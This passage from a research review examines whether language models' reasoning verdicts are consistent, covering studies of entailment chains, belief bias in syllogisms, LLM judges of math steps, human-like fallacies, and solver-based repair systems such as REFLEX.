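Tandon, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2019) had already tested in *WIQA* whether models' predictions chain, but for causal influence rather than entailment. For example, if a model predicts that a cloudy day reduces sunshine and that less sunshine reduces photosynthesis, its predictions chain if it also predicts that a cloudy day reduces photosynthesis. The best models were much less consistent than people. Influence doesn't always chain, though, because one change can affect an outcome through two routes that cancel out.

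### Comparing a whole with its parts

Srikanth and Rudinger (2025) ran a similar test on general language models in *NLI under the Microscope*, splitting hypotheses into small claims. In one example, the premise describes two young men climbing a tree, and the hypothesis is that two brothers are climbing a tree to get their Frisbee down. The small claims include "there are people climbing a tree" and "there are two people who are brothers".

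Each model first decided which parts of the hypothesis follow from the whole, and Srikanth and Rudinger discarded the rest. If the model also says that the premise entails the whole hypothesis, then to be consistent it must say that the premise entails every remaining part. This is a chain of entailment from A (the premise) to B (the hypothesis) to C (the part). The table shows how often six models broke it on 1,000 sentence pairs from SNLI.

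| Model | Accuracy on whole hypotheses | Cases with a broken chain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.5% | 11.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.2% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.7% | 17.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.8% | 21.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.1% | 29.6% |

GPT-4o mini was the most accurate model but broke the chain almost twice as often as GPT-4o.

These rates count a case as broken if the model rejects at least one part, so the rejection rate per part is lower. If each hypothesis had five parts and errors were independent, GPT-4o would reject about 2 percent of the parts and GPT-3.5 Turbo about 7 percent.

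A loose standard of entailment, which requires only that the premise make the hypothesis likely, doesn't excuse these violations. It can excuse a broken chain when the steps are merely likely, but here the second step, from the hypothesis to one of its parts, is strict. The hypothesis can't be true unless all its parts are, so each part is at least as likely as the whole. If the premise makes the hypothesis likely enough to accept, it does the same for every part. The loose standard could excuse a violation only if the model accepted a part that doesn't strictly follow from the hypothesis.

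Srikanth and Rudinger also report an overall consistency of 74 to 88 percent, but this figure depends partly on a rule that isn't logically valid. Under this rule, a premise that contradicts the hypothesis must also contradict at least one of its parts. But the premise "exactly one of Alex and Chris finished" contradicts "Alex and Chris finished" while contradicting neither "Alex finished" nor "Chris finished" on its own.

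Inconsistent verdicts were a useful sign that a model had misjudged the whole hypothesis. A model's verdicts were consistent in 80 to 90 percent of cases when it judged the whole correctly, but in only 41 to 75 percent when it did not.

Trying to fix the errors by trusting the parts and working out the whole from them made all six models less accurate. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 89.8 to 81.3 percent. Some of the parts are odd sentences, such as "there is a purpose for people climbing a tree", which may be harder to judge than the original.

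In other tasks, models' answers to detailed questions can be more reliable than their overall judgments. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) tested whether models' overall judgments about bias in medical trials match the judgments that a set of rules derives from their detailed answers. In one of the five areas of bias, nine of the ten models had more cases where only the rule-derived judgment was right than cases where only the direct judgment was right. However, this tests whether models follow a scoring procedure rather than how they judge entailment.

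### Orderings and family trees

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, tested chains of a simpler relation. They asked 12 models to compare real items by date, or places by location, covering every pair in both directions. If a model puts A before B, B before C, and C before A, no order fits its answers. The researchers found an order that fits the answers well, then divided the number of answers that contradicted it by the number of pairs.

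On a set of 20 items about art, DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.7 percent, GPT-4o 4.2 percent and o4-mini 14.7 percent. With 190 pairs and two answers for each, 7, 8 and 28 of the 380 answers, respectively, went against the order. All three models scored below 2 percent on the locations of US cities and states.

Several smaller models scored above 80 percent on some sets, but such scores don't necessarily show a failure to chain. A model that always answered "before", whichever item came first in the question, would contradict itself on every pair, and that alone would give it a score of 100 percent.

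These questions also have no premises, so the answers depend on what the model learned in training. Wrong dates alone can't explain the contradictions, because a model that used one fixed date for each item would order the items consistently even if every date were wrong. The contradictions therefore suggest that the models don't answer from a single stored timeline.

In other tasks, Lin and colleagues supplied the facts and scored the answers against a key, so the results measure accuracy. One task used an invented map of 20 places. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and o4-mini made no errors when they were given coordinates. When they were given only each place's position relative to the one before it, they had to add up to 19 relative positions together. GPT-4o was then wrong about 72 percent of the time, DeepSeek-R1 about 26 percent and o4-mini at most 3 percent.

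The three models also worked out relationships in a family of 11 people from ten stated facts. The error rate was 2.0 percent for o4-mini, 9.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 13.7 percent for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself by concluding that the same person was one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother.

### Do longer chains cause more errors?

Length alone reduces accuracy surprisingly little when the chain is simple. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave 16 open-weight models chains of 1 to 128 if-then rules about items named with random strings. Each prompt stated that the first item was true and asked about the last. With 128 rules, all seven models that answer directly were right every time. Of the nine that reason before answering, seven scored at least 95 percent, and the other two scored 85 and 70 percent.

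But the correct answer was always "True", so a model that said "True" to everything would also have scored 100 percent. In a separate test, Islam and colleagues added a premise that denied an item in the middle of the chain. The seven direct models almost never chose "Indeterminate", and usually still answered "True". Classical logic permits that answer when the premises conflict, but these models might not have been following the chains at all. Removing one rule from the middle of the chain would be a better test, because "True" would then be wrong.

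Adding irrelevant rules hurt performance more than lengthening the chain did. With a chain of only four rules and up to 128 irrelevant ones, seven of the 16 models fell below 95 percent, compared with two in the test of chain length.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a much sharper effect in *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*. Their prompts listed random pairs of equivalent variables and asked whether two variables were equivalent. With 144 variables and no reasoning before its answer, DeepSeek-V3.2 was wrong 4 percent of the time when the prompt listed the two as a pair, 58 percent when the shortest path between them had two links, and 85 percent when it had three.

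Zheng and colleagues describe this last figure as near-random, but guessing would give 50 percent. Since the correct answer is "yes" whenever a path exists, the model must have answered "no" most of the time. It accepted the stated links but usually rejected what followed from two of them. This is very close to a violation of transitivity, although Zheng and colleagues scored the answers against a key.

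Two differences may explain why small models could handle 128 links when a much larger one failed at two. Each of Islam and colleagues' rules leads to exactly one other, while Zheng and colleagues' links branch, so the model has to search for a path. The small models may also have leaned towards answering "True", which was always right, while DeepSeek-V3.2 leaned towards "no", which was wrong whenever a path existed.

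DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, was wrong less than 1 percent of the time, but its error rate rose from 0.04 percent with three links to 0.78 percent with seven. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating from step to step. But if each link carried the same risk, the error rate with seven links would be only about 0.09 percent. The actual rate roughly doubled with each extra link, so longer chains must also be harder in some other way, perhaps because the path is harder to find. Rates this small may also be based on only a few errors.

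Longer problems are harder even when they don't require more steps. When Jiang and Zhai asked about people standing in a line, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 98 percent with 4 people to 73 percent with 1,024. Since these questions can be answered from a single premise, the extra difficulty may come from finding that premise in a long text.

### Does writing out the intermediate steps help?

Reasoning before answering helps a great deal when the prompt states the links. With 144 variables, DeepSeek-V3.2's error rate at the hardest settings was above 90 percent when it answered directly and about 1 percent when it reasoned first. Stating the rules or adding worked examples made almost no difference. The model could already handle single links, so it probably struggled to combine them. If it writes down that a equals b, that b equals c, and then that a equals c, each new line needs only a short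 inference.

In Jiang and Zhai's test, reasoning made GPT-5.4 far more consistent and also more accurate. Its accuracy on the original wording rose from 77.1 percent without reasoning to 99.9 percent with high reasoning effort.

These results show that models can follow a stated chain when they reason. They don't show whether the models' separate verdicts on entailment are consistent with each other, and the tests by Wu and Last and by Srikanth and Rudinger don't compare the same model with and without reasoning. On the art items, where the model had to recall the facts, o4-mini was less consistent than GPT-4o even though it reasons before it answers.

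A model can also run out of tokens while reasoning through a long chain. Jiang and Zhai allowed Qwen3.5-27B up to 24,000 tokens per problem. On the original wording, every answer it finished was correct, but counting unfinished answers as wrong lowered its accuracy to 87.0 percent.

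## Are the violations random, or do they follow a pattern?

Many of the violations follow a pattern. When models answer without reasoning first, they accept a step more readily if its conclusion is true, and different models often miss the same errors. But some apparent patterns arise because a model tends to favour one answer in general, and noise can look like a meaningful effect if researchers retest only the cases a model got wrong.

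An error is random if it depends on chance, such as which token the model happens to sample. It is systematic if something about the step, its wording or the model makes it predictable. Researchers can look for several signs of a systematic error:

- The model repeats the error when it gets the same prompt again.
- The model's errors lean in one direction, for example towards accepting steps with true conclusions.
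- Other models make errors on the same steps.
- A rule based on past errors predicts errors on new steps.

Most signs that violations follow a pattern can mislead. At temperature zero, a model tends to repeat its answer even if it was almost undecided. A model that answers "no" to everything makes all its errors in one direction, regardless of what the steps contain. Several models may be marked wrong on the same step because the answer key is wrong. Predicting errors on new steps is the hardest test to pass by accident, as long as the rule used to predict them is more specific than "this model often answers no".

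### Belief bias

Belief bias is the tendency to accept steps with believable conclusions and reject steps with unbelievable ones, whether or not the steps are valid. Psychologists have studied it in people for decades, mostly with syllogisms.

Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 40 syllogisms, each in four versions: the original, one with nonsense in place of the meaningful words ("all calculators are machines" became "all blargs are zimons"), one with the premises reversed, and one with both changes. They then compared accuracy on two groups of items. In the matching group, the step is either valid and believable or invalid and unbelievable. In the conflicting group, it is either valid but unbelievable or invalid but believable.

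Twelve of the 14 models did better on the matching group, and the average gap was 10.8 percentage points. The gap was below 2 points for the four most accurate models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models also gave the same verdict on all four versions of a syllogism 96 to 99 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

However, much of the average gap may come from an imbalance between the groups rather than from belief. The imbalance arose because Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. Their item counts imply that 64 of the 82 matching items are invalid, but only 20 of the 78 conflicting ones. A model that rejected every item would therefore score 78 percent on the matching group and 26 percent on the conflicting group, a gap of 52 points.

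We can use the published precision and recall figures to estimate how often each model accepted valid and invalid syllogisms overall. From these rates, we can work out the gap each model would have if believability made no difference.

| Model | Measured gap | Gap expected without belief bias |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +46.9 | about +43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +31.6 | about +23 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | +28.0 | about +30 |
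| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | +12.5 | about +2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −13.7 | about −25 |
| Average of all 14 | +10.8 | about +7 |

On this estimate, belief accounts for about 4 of the 10.8 points. Llama 3.2 3B has the largest gap mainly because it rejected almost everything. Gemma 3 27B has the usual bias toward believable conclusions after adjusting for its tendency to accept most syllogisms, though it seemed to be biased against them before that adjustment.

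Bertolazzi and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing true and false conclusions separately for valid and invalid syllogisms. A model that rejected every syllogism would show no bias on their measure. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B accepted each kind of syllogism when it answered without reasoning.

| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | 100% | 61% |
| **Invalid** | 32% | 2% |

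A true conclusion raised acceptance by 39 points for valid syllogisms and 31 points for invalid ones. All ten models in the study favored true conclusions when they answered directly, with scores from 0.063 to 0.418 on a scale where 1 means that truth alone decides the verdict. This is good evidence of a systematic error, although the models come from only three families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3) and probably share much of their training data.

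### How models represent truth and validity

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the source of the bias inside the models. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. The researchers recorded this point just before the model answered, averaged the points for syllogisms the model judged valid, and subtracted the average for those it judged invalid. This gave a direction from "invalid" to "valid".

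A second direction, from "false" to "true", comes from asking the model whether single statements such as "all evergreens are pines" are true in the real world. Both directions are based on the model's own verdicts rather than the correct answers, so they describe what the model treats as valid or true.

The researchers tested whether the directions affect the model's verdicts by adding them to its internal state or subtracting them, a technique called steering. In the later layers, steering along the validity direction reversed nearly every verdict on validity, and steering along the truth direction did the same for verdicts on truth.

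The two directions were similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was 0.48 to 0.64 in the two models that the researchers studied most closely. For comparison, they built directions for two unrelated tasks, telling harmful requests from harmless ones and telling broader terms from narrower ones. The cosine similarity between these directions and the validity direction was between −0.17 and 0.13.

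Steering along the truth direction also changed verdicts on validity, and vice versa. In nine of the ten models, this steering reversed more than three quarters of the verdicts in at least one layer. Bertolazzi and colleagues conclude that models conflate truth and validity.

Another possibility is that both directions partly represent a readiness to give an approving answer. The researchers measured them just before the model outputs "true" or "valid", which are close in meaning. The comparison tasks don't rule this out, because "harmless" and "hypernym" (a broader term) aren't approving in the same way.

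Two further results suggest that the similarity is related to belief bias. First, models with more similar directions tended to be more biased, by about 0.06 for each extra 0.1 of similarity. Second, the researchers reduced the bias by steering. They took the average difference between a model's internal states in the validity task and in the truth task, and added 1.5 times that difference to the model's internal states while it judged validity. Qwen2.5-32B's bias fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but its accuracy rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 percent, so the steering must have introduced nearly as many errors as it removed.

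Reasoning before answering greatly reduces belief bias in most models. It moves the internal states for "valid" and "invalid" further apart, leaving fewer borderline cases, but it doesn't make the two directions less similar. Perhaps a true conclusion still pushes the model towards "valid" after it has reasoned, but this rarely changes the verdict.

Studies of individual model components, such as attention heads, also suggest that logic and belief interact. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that Kim and colleagues found that models learn reasoning mechanisms that don't depend on content, but that world knowledge interferes with them. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), the interference comes from additional attention heads.

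None of this explains why the interference arises. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect it comes from the training data, since most valid arguments that people write down also have true premises. The data would then contain few valid arguments with false conclusions, but the researchers haven't tested this idea.

### Invalid steps that judges accept

Models that judge mathematical reasoning may similarly miss errors in steps that look routine. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 correct solutions and had a language model rewrite one step in each so that it no longer followed from the earlier steps. They then asked three models whether the rewritten step followed.

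| Judge | Accepted the altered step | Rejected the original step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.3% | 11.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.0% | 10.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.3% | 29.6% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most errors, but partly because it rejected more steps of every kind.

When o4-mini wrongly accepted a step, its explanation typically used phrases such as "directly follows" and "a valid next step". Mittal and Arike take this as a sign that the model was judging by plausibility. This is weak evidence, because a model that has accepted a step will naturally write that the step follows, however it reached its verdict.

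The altered steps that o4-mini accepted contained fewer mathematical symbols than the ones it rejected, and more procedural words such as "let", "cancel" and "substitute". o4-mini caught 93 percent of the altered steps where only a number had changed, but 81 percent of those with moderate rewording. It may be better at checking symbols than descriptions of a procedure. But o4-mini accepted only 36 altered steps, and some of them may not have been errors. For example, "let" often introduces a definition, and choosing a different definition isn't a logical mistake.

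The judges' mistakes overlapped much more than chance would predict. Based on the published counts, GPT-4.1 must have missed at least 23 of the 36 altered steps that o4-mini missed, or 64 percent, compared with 17 percent of all altered steps. Only four of the 36 were missed by o4-mini alone. These numbers suggest that several judges miss the same steps, although Mittal and Arike describe the overlap as low. Either those steps are hard to check, or the rewriting left them valid.

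A different test in the same study shows how random errors can produce a one-sided result. The judges saw whole solutions and had to name the first step that didn't follow. On average, they named a step 0.4 to 1.2 steps before the altered one. Mittal and Arike suggest that judges stop at the first suspicious step. But the judges also reported errors in 40 to 55 percent of the correct solutions. Since a false alarm changes the answer only if it comes before the altered step, even randomly placed false alarms would make the average answer too early.

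### Fallacies that resemble human ones

Belief bias can't explain errors about invented things, since nobody has beliefs about whether "cosmic dust is transmuting". Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, tested whether such errors match the mistakes people make. They used the erotetic theory of reasoning, whose name comes from the Greek word for a question. According to this theory, people treat a premise with "or" as a question with several possible answers, and treat the next premise as a clue to which answer is right. For example:

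*Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace?*

It doesn't follow that Mary has an ace. Sally could have a king while John has a queen and someone else has a jack. But the king in the second premise matches the first alternative, so people tend to ignore the other alternative. In an experiment, 60 percent of people said that Mary has an ace.

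A computer program based on the theory generated 383 problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy. The problems were about invented or unusual subjects, such as alchemy and the properties of new planets. Richardson and colleagues asked 38 models what, if anything, followed from the premises, so the models had to come up with the conclusion themselves instead of judging a given step.

On average, 40.6 percent of a model's answers were correct. Models that rank higher in Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, were no more accurate, but a larger share of their errors were the fallacies that the theory predicts. The correlation between Arena rank and this share was modest, at 0.36, where 1 would mean that the two rankings match perfectly.

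These fallacies were still a minority of the answers. The published percentages and test statistics imply about 25 predicted fallacies in 383 problems for GPT-4.5, 63 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 139 for Mistral Small. The other answers were either correct or mistakes that the theory did not predict.

A simpler rule than the erotetic theory might also predict some of the fallacies. In one problem, the premises were that moon 2 either is or is not visible to the naked eye, and that either asteroid B or moon 2 is visible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet concluded that moon 2 is visible. The erotetic theory predicts this answer, but so does a tendency to repeat whichever statement appears most often in the premises. Researchers would need problems where the two explanations predict different answers to tell them apart.

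### Reversing the premises

The order of premises affects people's reasoning, though it shouldn't matter in logic. Richardson and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Girotto, Mazzocco and Tasso that found this effect for inferences with "if". Order also matters in the erotetic theory, because a premise can only act as a clue if the question comes first.

When Richardson and colleagues reversed the premises, the number of fallacies fell by 20 to 88 percent, depending on the model. The drop was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models. GPT-4.5's count fell from about 25 to 8, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 63 to 22.

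Some of this drop could be noise. Suppose a model commits a certain fallacy in half of its attempts. If we collect the problems where it did so and ask them again with the order unchanged, about half of the fallacies will disappear. Richardson and colleagues don't report a second run in the original order, which would have measured this effect. They also don't say whether GPT-4.5's 8 fallacies include new ones on problems it had previously got right. If they do, chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop. If all 8 were on problems from the original 25, chance could explain much of it.

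The paper's printed example changes both the order of the premises and the subject. Gemma 2 9B committed a fallacy in a problem about psychic abilities, and avoided it when the premises were reversed and the subject was bioengineered organisms.

Other tests of order give mixed results. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* mentions earlier work in which even the largest models of Google's PaLM 2 family were sensitive to the order of the variables in a syllogism. Jiang and Zhai found that reshuffling premises about people in a line changed few verdicts beyond the usual noise. Order may matter more when an early premise sets up alternatives, as the erotetic theory predicts, but these studies differ in too many other ways to show this.

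### How similar are the errors of models and people?

The erotetic study compared models with a theory of how people reason, whereas *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) compared 46 models directly with 142 people. Its questions were about everyday causes and effects rather than validity. In one, soup is on a table, Ali turns on the stove, and the participant chooses whether the soup gets warmer or colder.

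People were right only 71 percent of the time, and their accuracy depended on details that should be irrelevant. When the item on the table was coffee, 79 percent correctly said that it would get colder, but when it was stew, less than 1 percent did. People probably pictured the stew on the stove rather than on the table.

Many models found the same kinds of questions hard that people did. Gemma 4 12B matched people most closely, with results across 22 groups of questions that had a correlation of 0.89 with people's accuracy. The strongest models, including GPT-5.2 (87 percent accurate) and DeepSeek-R1 (90 percent), were less similar to people because they avoided many human errors.

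People's errors were also fairly stable. Studdiford and Lupyan gave another 70 people some of the questions twice, and the correlation between their first and second results was 0.60. They report that people were 3.84 times as likely to get a question wrong the second time if they had got it wrong the first time. That figure is hard to interpret because they also say they repeated only the questions people had got wrong, which would leave no correct first answers for comparison.

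To find out why models resemble people, Studdiford and Lupyan looked for attention heads that respond to the specific things mentioned, such as a painting or a mountain, and heads that respond to the relation between them, such as "north of". They found both kinds, but switching off the heads for specific things reduced the match with people far more than switching off the heads for relations.

This result may not carry over to judging validity. In everyday situations, it often matters which objects are involved. For example, stew is more likely than coffee to be on a stove. Using that knowledge usually helps, though it sometimes leads to mistakes in puzzles. Questions about validity explicitly require the reader to set such knowledge aside.

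Belief bias also takes a somewhat different form in people. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) found that belief affected people's verdicts more for invalid syllogisms than for valid ones. People were especially prone to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Of the ten models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested without reasoning, nine showed the opposite pattern, with the truth of the conclusion having a larger effect on valid syllogisms. In the tenth, the effects were equal. Qwen2.5-7B's main problem was rejecting valid syllogisms with false conclusions. It accepted only 29 percent of these, but every valid syllogism with a true conclusion.

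This comparison has a weakness that psychologists have long debated. Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 19 percent of invalid syllogisms even when their conclusions were true, so false conclusions could lower that rate by at most 19 points. A model that accepted more invalid syllogisms would have room for a larger drop and might look more human.

### Which explanation fits best?

Researchers have proposed several explanations for these errors, which make different predictions.

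| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Errors change when the prompt is repeated and have no common direction | Fits many changes after rewording, but not belief bias |
| A lean towards one answer | Errors go in one direction whatever the content | Explains much of the gap that Poddar and colleagues measured, but not the bias that Bertolazzi and colleagues found |
| Plausibility | Verdicts depend on whether the conclusion is believable | Fits syllogisms about familiar things, but not errors about invented ones |
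| Human-like heuristics | Models commit the same fallacies as people, with the same order effects | Fits a minority of answers to the erotetic problems, and fits the strongest models less well |
| Pattern matching | Irrelevant changes in content change the answer | Fits everyday reasoning in many models, but doesn't say which changes will matter |

These explanations can all be partly right, since a single model can be noisy, lean towards "no" and favor true conclusions at once. They also apply to different kinds of error. For example, GPT-5.4-mini's trouble with extra negations in Gu and Chen's test is systematic but has no obvious connection to plausibility.

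Pattern matching is the hardest explanation to test because it is so broad. The patterns a model matches could include plausibility or the alternatives in the erotetic theory. Even modus ponens is a pattern, and a model that matched it correctly on any subject would be reasoning well. The explanation becomes useful only when researchers specify the pattern, as when Studdiford and Lupyan used content-sensitive heads to predict people's accuracy on questions they hadn't used to fit the prediction.

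One experiment could separate several of these explanations. Researchers could give a model the same valid and invalid forms with equal numbers of true, false and nonsense conclusions, present the premises in both orders, and repeat every prompt several times. If plausibility drives the errors, the model should accept true conclusions most often, false ones least often and nonsense ones at a rate in between. If the model merely favours one answer, it should accept all three at the same rate within each form. If premise order matters, swapping the premises should change the answers more often than repeating an identical prompt does. Averaging over the repetitions should remove most of the noise.

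## Can a consistent set of steps be built from an inconsistent judge?

Yes, a program can collect a model's verdicts, find the conflicts, and overturn the weakest verdicts until the verdicts are consistent. In the fullest test, this repair removed between two thirds and three quarters of the violations but left accuracy almost unchanged. The model itself stays as inconsistent as before, and the repaired set can still contain bad steps. Researchers have also trained models to be more consistent, with mixed results.

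### Explanations made of accepted steps

Entailer (2022) was an early attempt to build a consistent set of steps. It answers questions with explanations made of steps the model accepts. Tafjord and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter language model to propose premises for a conclusion, score whether a statement is true, and score whether a conclusion follows from its premises. For the conclusion "a paperclip is made of metal", the model proposed the premises "a paperclip is made of steel" and "steel is a metal". It gave the first premise a score of 0.995 and the step from the premises to the conclusion a score of 0.998.

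Entailer multiplies these scores to get a score for the whole explanation. It then tries to explain each premise in the same way, but keeps the extra step only if it raises the score. This helps when the model is unsure of a conclusion but sure of what supports it. For instance, the model was unsure whether a suit of armor conducts electricity, but confident that armor is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity.

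Entailer chose the answer with the best explanation and was right on 75.2 percent of the science questions in OBQA and 75.4 percent of those in QuaRTz. The same model scored 75.2 and 74.1 percent when asked directly, so choosing by explanation did not lower accuracy. People judged that the conclusion clearly followed in over 70 percent of Entailer's explanations of correct answers, compared with 34 percent for the older system Macaw.

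The model's approval didn't guarantee that a step was valid. Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 questions that Entailer got wrong but the model got right when answering directly, and attributed 47 percent of these errors to faulty reasoning. In one explanation, Entailer inferred that "cooking food requires a fire to be built" from the premises that cooking requires heating the food and that fire can heat things. Entailer also had no way to handle cases where the model judged two contradictory statements true.

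### A graph of beliefs and steps

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, addressed such contradictions with a system called REFLEX, which adds a layer of checking on top of Entailer's model. They count a model as believing a statement if it answers "yes" when asked whether the statement is true. REFLEX builds a "belief graph" for each question as follows:

1. It turns each possible answer into a statement, and records whether the model believes it and how confidently.
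2. It writes the negation of each statement and joins the two with an exclusive-or link, which requires exactly one of them to be true.
3. It has the model propose premises p for each statement h, and then score the step by asking, in effect, "does p imply h?" The step becomes a rule: if all the premises are true, h must be true.
4. It repeats the process for the premises and the negations, up to five levels deep.
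5. It adds a requirement that exactly one of the possible answers be true.

The graphs had more than 350 nodes on average. Earlier systems had used similar repairs on simpler material. BeliefBank relied on handwritten rules, and Maieutic Prompting had the model generate rules without checking that the model accepted them.

REFLEX passes the graph to a weighted MaxSAT solver. An ordinary satisfiability solver looks for a way to label every statement true or false without breaking any constraint. A weighted MaxSAT solver assigns a penalty for breaking each constraint and finds the labels with the lowest total penalty. In REFLEX, the penalty for reversing a belief is larger if the model was confident in it, and the penalty for breaking a rule is larger if the model was confident in the step.

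### The melting ice

One question asks whether heating ice changes its chemical make-up, leaves a puddle, or makes it even colder. The model judged the correct answer, "heating ice will leave a puddle", to be false. But it judged it true that heating ice will cause the ice to melt and that melting will result in a puddle, and it judged the step from these premises to the correct answer to be valid. It also judged "heating ice will *not* leave a puddle" to be false.

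Kassner and colleagues don't give the penalties for this example. The last one below comes from REFLEX's settings, and the others are invented.

| Change | Price |
|---|---|
| Deny that heating ice melts it | 0.80 |
| Deny that melting results in a puddle | 0.90 |
| Drop the step | 0.95 |
| Believe that heating ice will leave a puddle | 0.60 |
| Believe that heating ice will not leave a puddle | 0.70 |
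| Break the exclusive-or link | 1.10 |

If the solver keeps the model's denial that heating ice will leave a puddle, it incurs a penalty of at least 0.80 to resolve the conflict over the step and at least 0.70 to resolve the one over the link, for a total of at least 1.50. Reversing the denial resolves both conflicts with a penalty of 0.60. REFLEX's solver reversed it, and REFLEX gave the correct answer.

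### More consistent, but no more accurate

To measure consistency, Kassner and colleagues use the conditional violation rate from Li and colleagues, which they write as τ (tau):

τ = (rules whose premises are all believed but whose conclusion is not) ÷ (rules whose premises are all believed)

Consistency is 1 − τ. The ice step counts as a violation before the repair and as a rule that applies and holds afterwards.

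| | EntailmentBank | OBQA | QuaRTz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, model alone | 87.0% | 88.2% | 85.7% |
| Consistency, REFLEX | 96.1% | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| Accuracy, model alone | 79.4% | 74.0% | 80.2% |
| Accuracy, REFLEX | 79.9% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

On EntailmentBank, a third set of science questions, the violation rate fell from 13.0 to 3.9 percent. REFLEX discards any rule that is still broken after the repair, so the final explanations contain no violations. The 96 percent figures include the discarded rules.

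Accuracy barely moved because the solver uses only the model's own beliefs and confidence, so it corrects some wrong answers and changes some correct ones to wrong. On the questions that Kassner and colleagues used to tune REFLEX's settings, accuracy rose from 78.6 to 81.8 percent, but no test set showed a gain that large.

They also ran the solver on the tuning questions, leaving out one kind of constraint at a time. On these questions, consistency was 87.5 percent for the model alone and 96.1 percent for the full system.

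| Hidden from the solver | Consistency |
|---|---|
| Steps the model proposed | 93.8% |
| Exclusive-or links | 90.4% |
| Requirement of exactly one answer | 95.8% |

So the links between statements and their negations contributed more than the steps did. This is unsurprising given REFLEX's settings, which rescale the model's scores. The penalty is 1.10 for breaking an exclusive-or link, about 0.64 for reversing a belief with a score of 0.95, and only about 0.17 for dropping a step with the same score. A step therefore has much influence only if the model is almost certain of it.

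### How a consistent set can keep a bad step

The solver doesn't check whether a step is valid, only how confident the model is in it. Kassner and colleagues found that REFLEX sometimes kept a bad rule because the model believed it strongly. One such rule came from this step:

*Some animals catch their prey with trickery. A spider is a kind of animal. So spiders catch their prey with trickery.*

This is invalid, and the same pattern would show that cows catch their prey with trickery. Suppose the model judges the conclusion false, and reversing that judgment carries a penalty of 0.5, while rejecting the step or any premise carries a penalty of 0.9. The solver minimizes the penalty by accepting the conclusion. The set is then consistent, but it still contains the invalid step, which now supports a new belief. If the model had been less sure of the step, so that rejecting it carried a penalty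 below 0.5, the solver would have dropped it instead.

A valid step can also lead to an error if its premises are false. The model judged it true that a river delta is a kind of water reservoir and that a water reservoir could always provide fresh water. It judged it false that river deltas are reservoirs that could always provide fresh water. The solver reversed this last verdict, the only correct one of the three. Kassner and colleagues reviewed 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong and attributed about 30 percent to false beliefs, 30 percent to missing rules and 10 percent to bad rules.

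Coherence alone may not settle which statements to accept. In *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, Huntsman (2025) had OpenAI's o1-mini rate how well the claims in an argument fit together. A program then split the claims into two groups, keeping consistent claims together and separating conflicting ones. For the Melian Dialogue, an ancient Greek debate in which Athens demands that the island of Melos submit, the program put all but one of the Athenian claims in one group and all but one of the Melian claims in the other. But the split scores the same whichever group one accepts, so Huntsman relies on an outside fact or a person to choose.

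Comparing claims in pairs also misses some conflicts. Huntsman and Thomas (2025), in *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, note that the classical method has no natural way to relate three or more statements at once. Most reasoning steps need such a relation. For example, "If Alex finished, then Chris finished", "Alex finished" and "Chris did not finish" can't all be true, although any two of them can. REFLEX's rules can represent this conflict.

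### Repair with newer models

Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX only with Entailer's model. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) ran the closest test on newer models in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*. They gave models sets of premises on topics such as scheduling or access control and asked several related questions about each set. For each question, the model had to say whether the premises entail a statement, contradict it or leave it unknown.

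The model then translated each of its answers into a logical formula, and a solver checked whether the formulas and the premises could all be true together. If they couldn't, the solver identified the conflicting answers, and the model had up to two attempts to revise them. The table compares this method with answering directly and with taking a majority vote over 20 answers, each with written reasoning.

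| | DeepSeek-R1: sets without conflict | DeepSeek-R1: accuracy | Llama 3.3 70B: sets without conflict | Llama 3.3 70B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 56% | 80% | 50% | 76% |
| Majority vote | 63% | 86% | 57% | 82% |
| Solver and revision | 94% | 85% | 90% | 81% |

Voting improved accuracy but left conflicts in more than a third of the sets, because it settles each question separately. The solver removed most of the conflicts, was nearly as accurate as voting, and took a little over half as long. The exact levels are uncertain because DeepSeek-R1's accuracy before repair is 80 percent in one of the paper's tables and 68 percent in another, but both tables show a large gain in consistency.

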